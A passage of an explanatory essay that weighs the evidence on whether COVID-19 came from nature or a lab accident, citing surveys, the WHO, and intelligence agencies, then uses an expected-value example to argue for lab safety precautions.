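The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries around the time of the verdict. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident a 21% chance. About a fifth of them thought an accident was more likely. Superforecasters who studied the question gave a natural origin a 75% chance. These figures are far less extreme than the judges' calculations.

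In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of evidence favoured a natural origin for COVID-19, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). It also said the question would remain open without more data, because China had not supplied much of what the group needed to assess a leak. China's secrecy is weak evidence for either side, because officials could want to hide a badly regulated wildlife trade as much as a laboratory accident.

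American intelligence agencies are more divided. Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* reports that the CIA considers a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence, and that the FBI agrees, with moderate confidence. In 2023, several other agencies leaned towards a natural origin, with low confidence. An agency's opinion could add something to the scientists' if it rests on secret evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin, but this is the administration's official position rather than further evidence.

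The dispute was still going on in late 2026. At a Senate hearing on 29 July, Anthony Fauci, former head of the US infectious disease institute, declined to answer questions more than 100 times on his lawyers' advice. In August, Weissman (2026) circulated a draft arguing that cases were already fairly widespread before the first ones linked to the market. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had released another set of documents in June, listed in its *Document Index* (2026). A retired CIA officer was disputing the office's reasons for withholding others, according to Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026), published by a campaign group. Nobody had found an infected animal from the market or shown that the Wuhan institute had a close ancestor of the virus.

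A reader could start with the survey's 21% probability of a research accident. Those experts already knew about the market, the laboratory and the furin cleavage site, so multiplying the odds by the debate's likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice. If the CIA's later shift towards a leak has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to about 29%. The judges' verdicts and the WHO group's report count against a leak, though both rest largely on evidence the experts had already seen. A probability between 10% and 30% seems reasonable.

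### Acting on a small probability

People often have to act before they know who is right, and a claim that is probably false can still justify a precaution. The rule is to act if

probability that the claim is true × benefit of acting if it is true > cost of acting

Suppose stricter safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous coronaviruses would cost $500 million a year. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, laboratory accidents are a serious danger, and the rules would prevent an average of $20 billion of harm a year (both figures are invented). If there is a 10% chance that it did, the expected benefit is $2 billion a year, four times the cost. The rules would be worth having at any probability above 2.5%, and probably below that, since they could prevent future accidents even if COVID-19 came from an animal.

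People who disagree about the origin can therefore agree on what to do. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, leans towards a lab leak but has called for safer laboratories and closer monitoring of contact between people and wildlife. "We probably should just do both," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture*. The virologist Jesse Bloom also wants to reduce both risks while scientists keep investigating.

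The cost has to include whatever is lost if the claim is false. If the stricter rules also delayed useful vaccine research, and the full cost came to $3 billion a year, a 20% chance of a leak would still justify them but a 10% chance no longer would. The two probabilities would then lead to different decisions, and only then would it be worth arguing about which is right.
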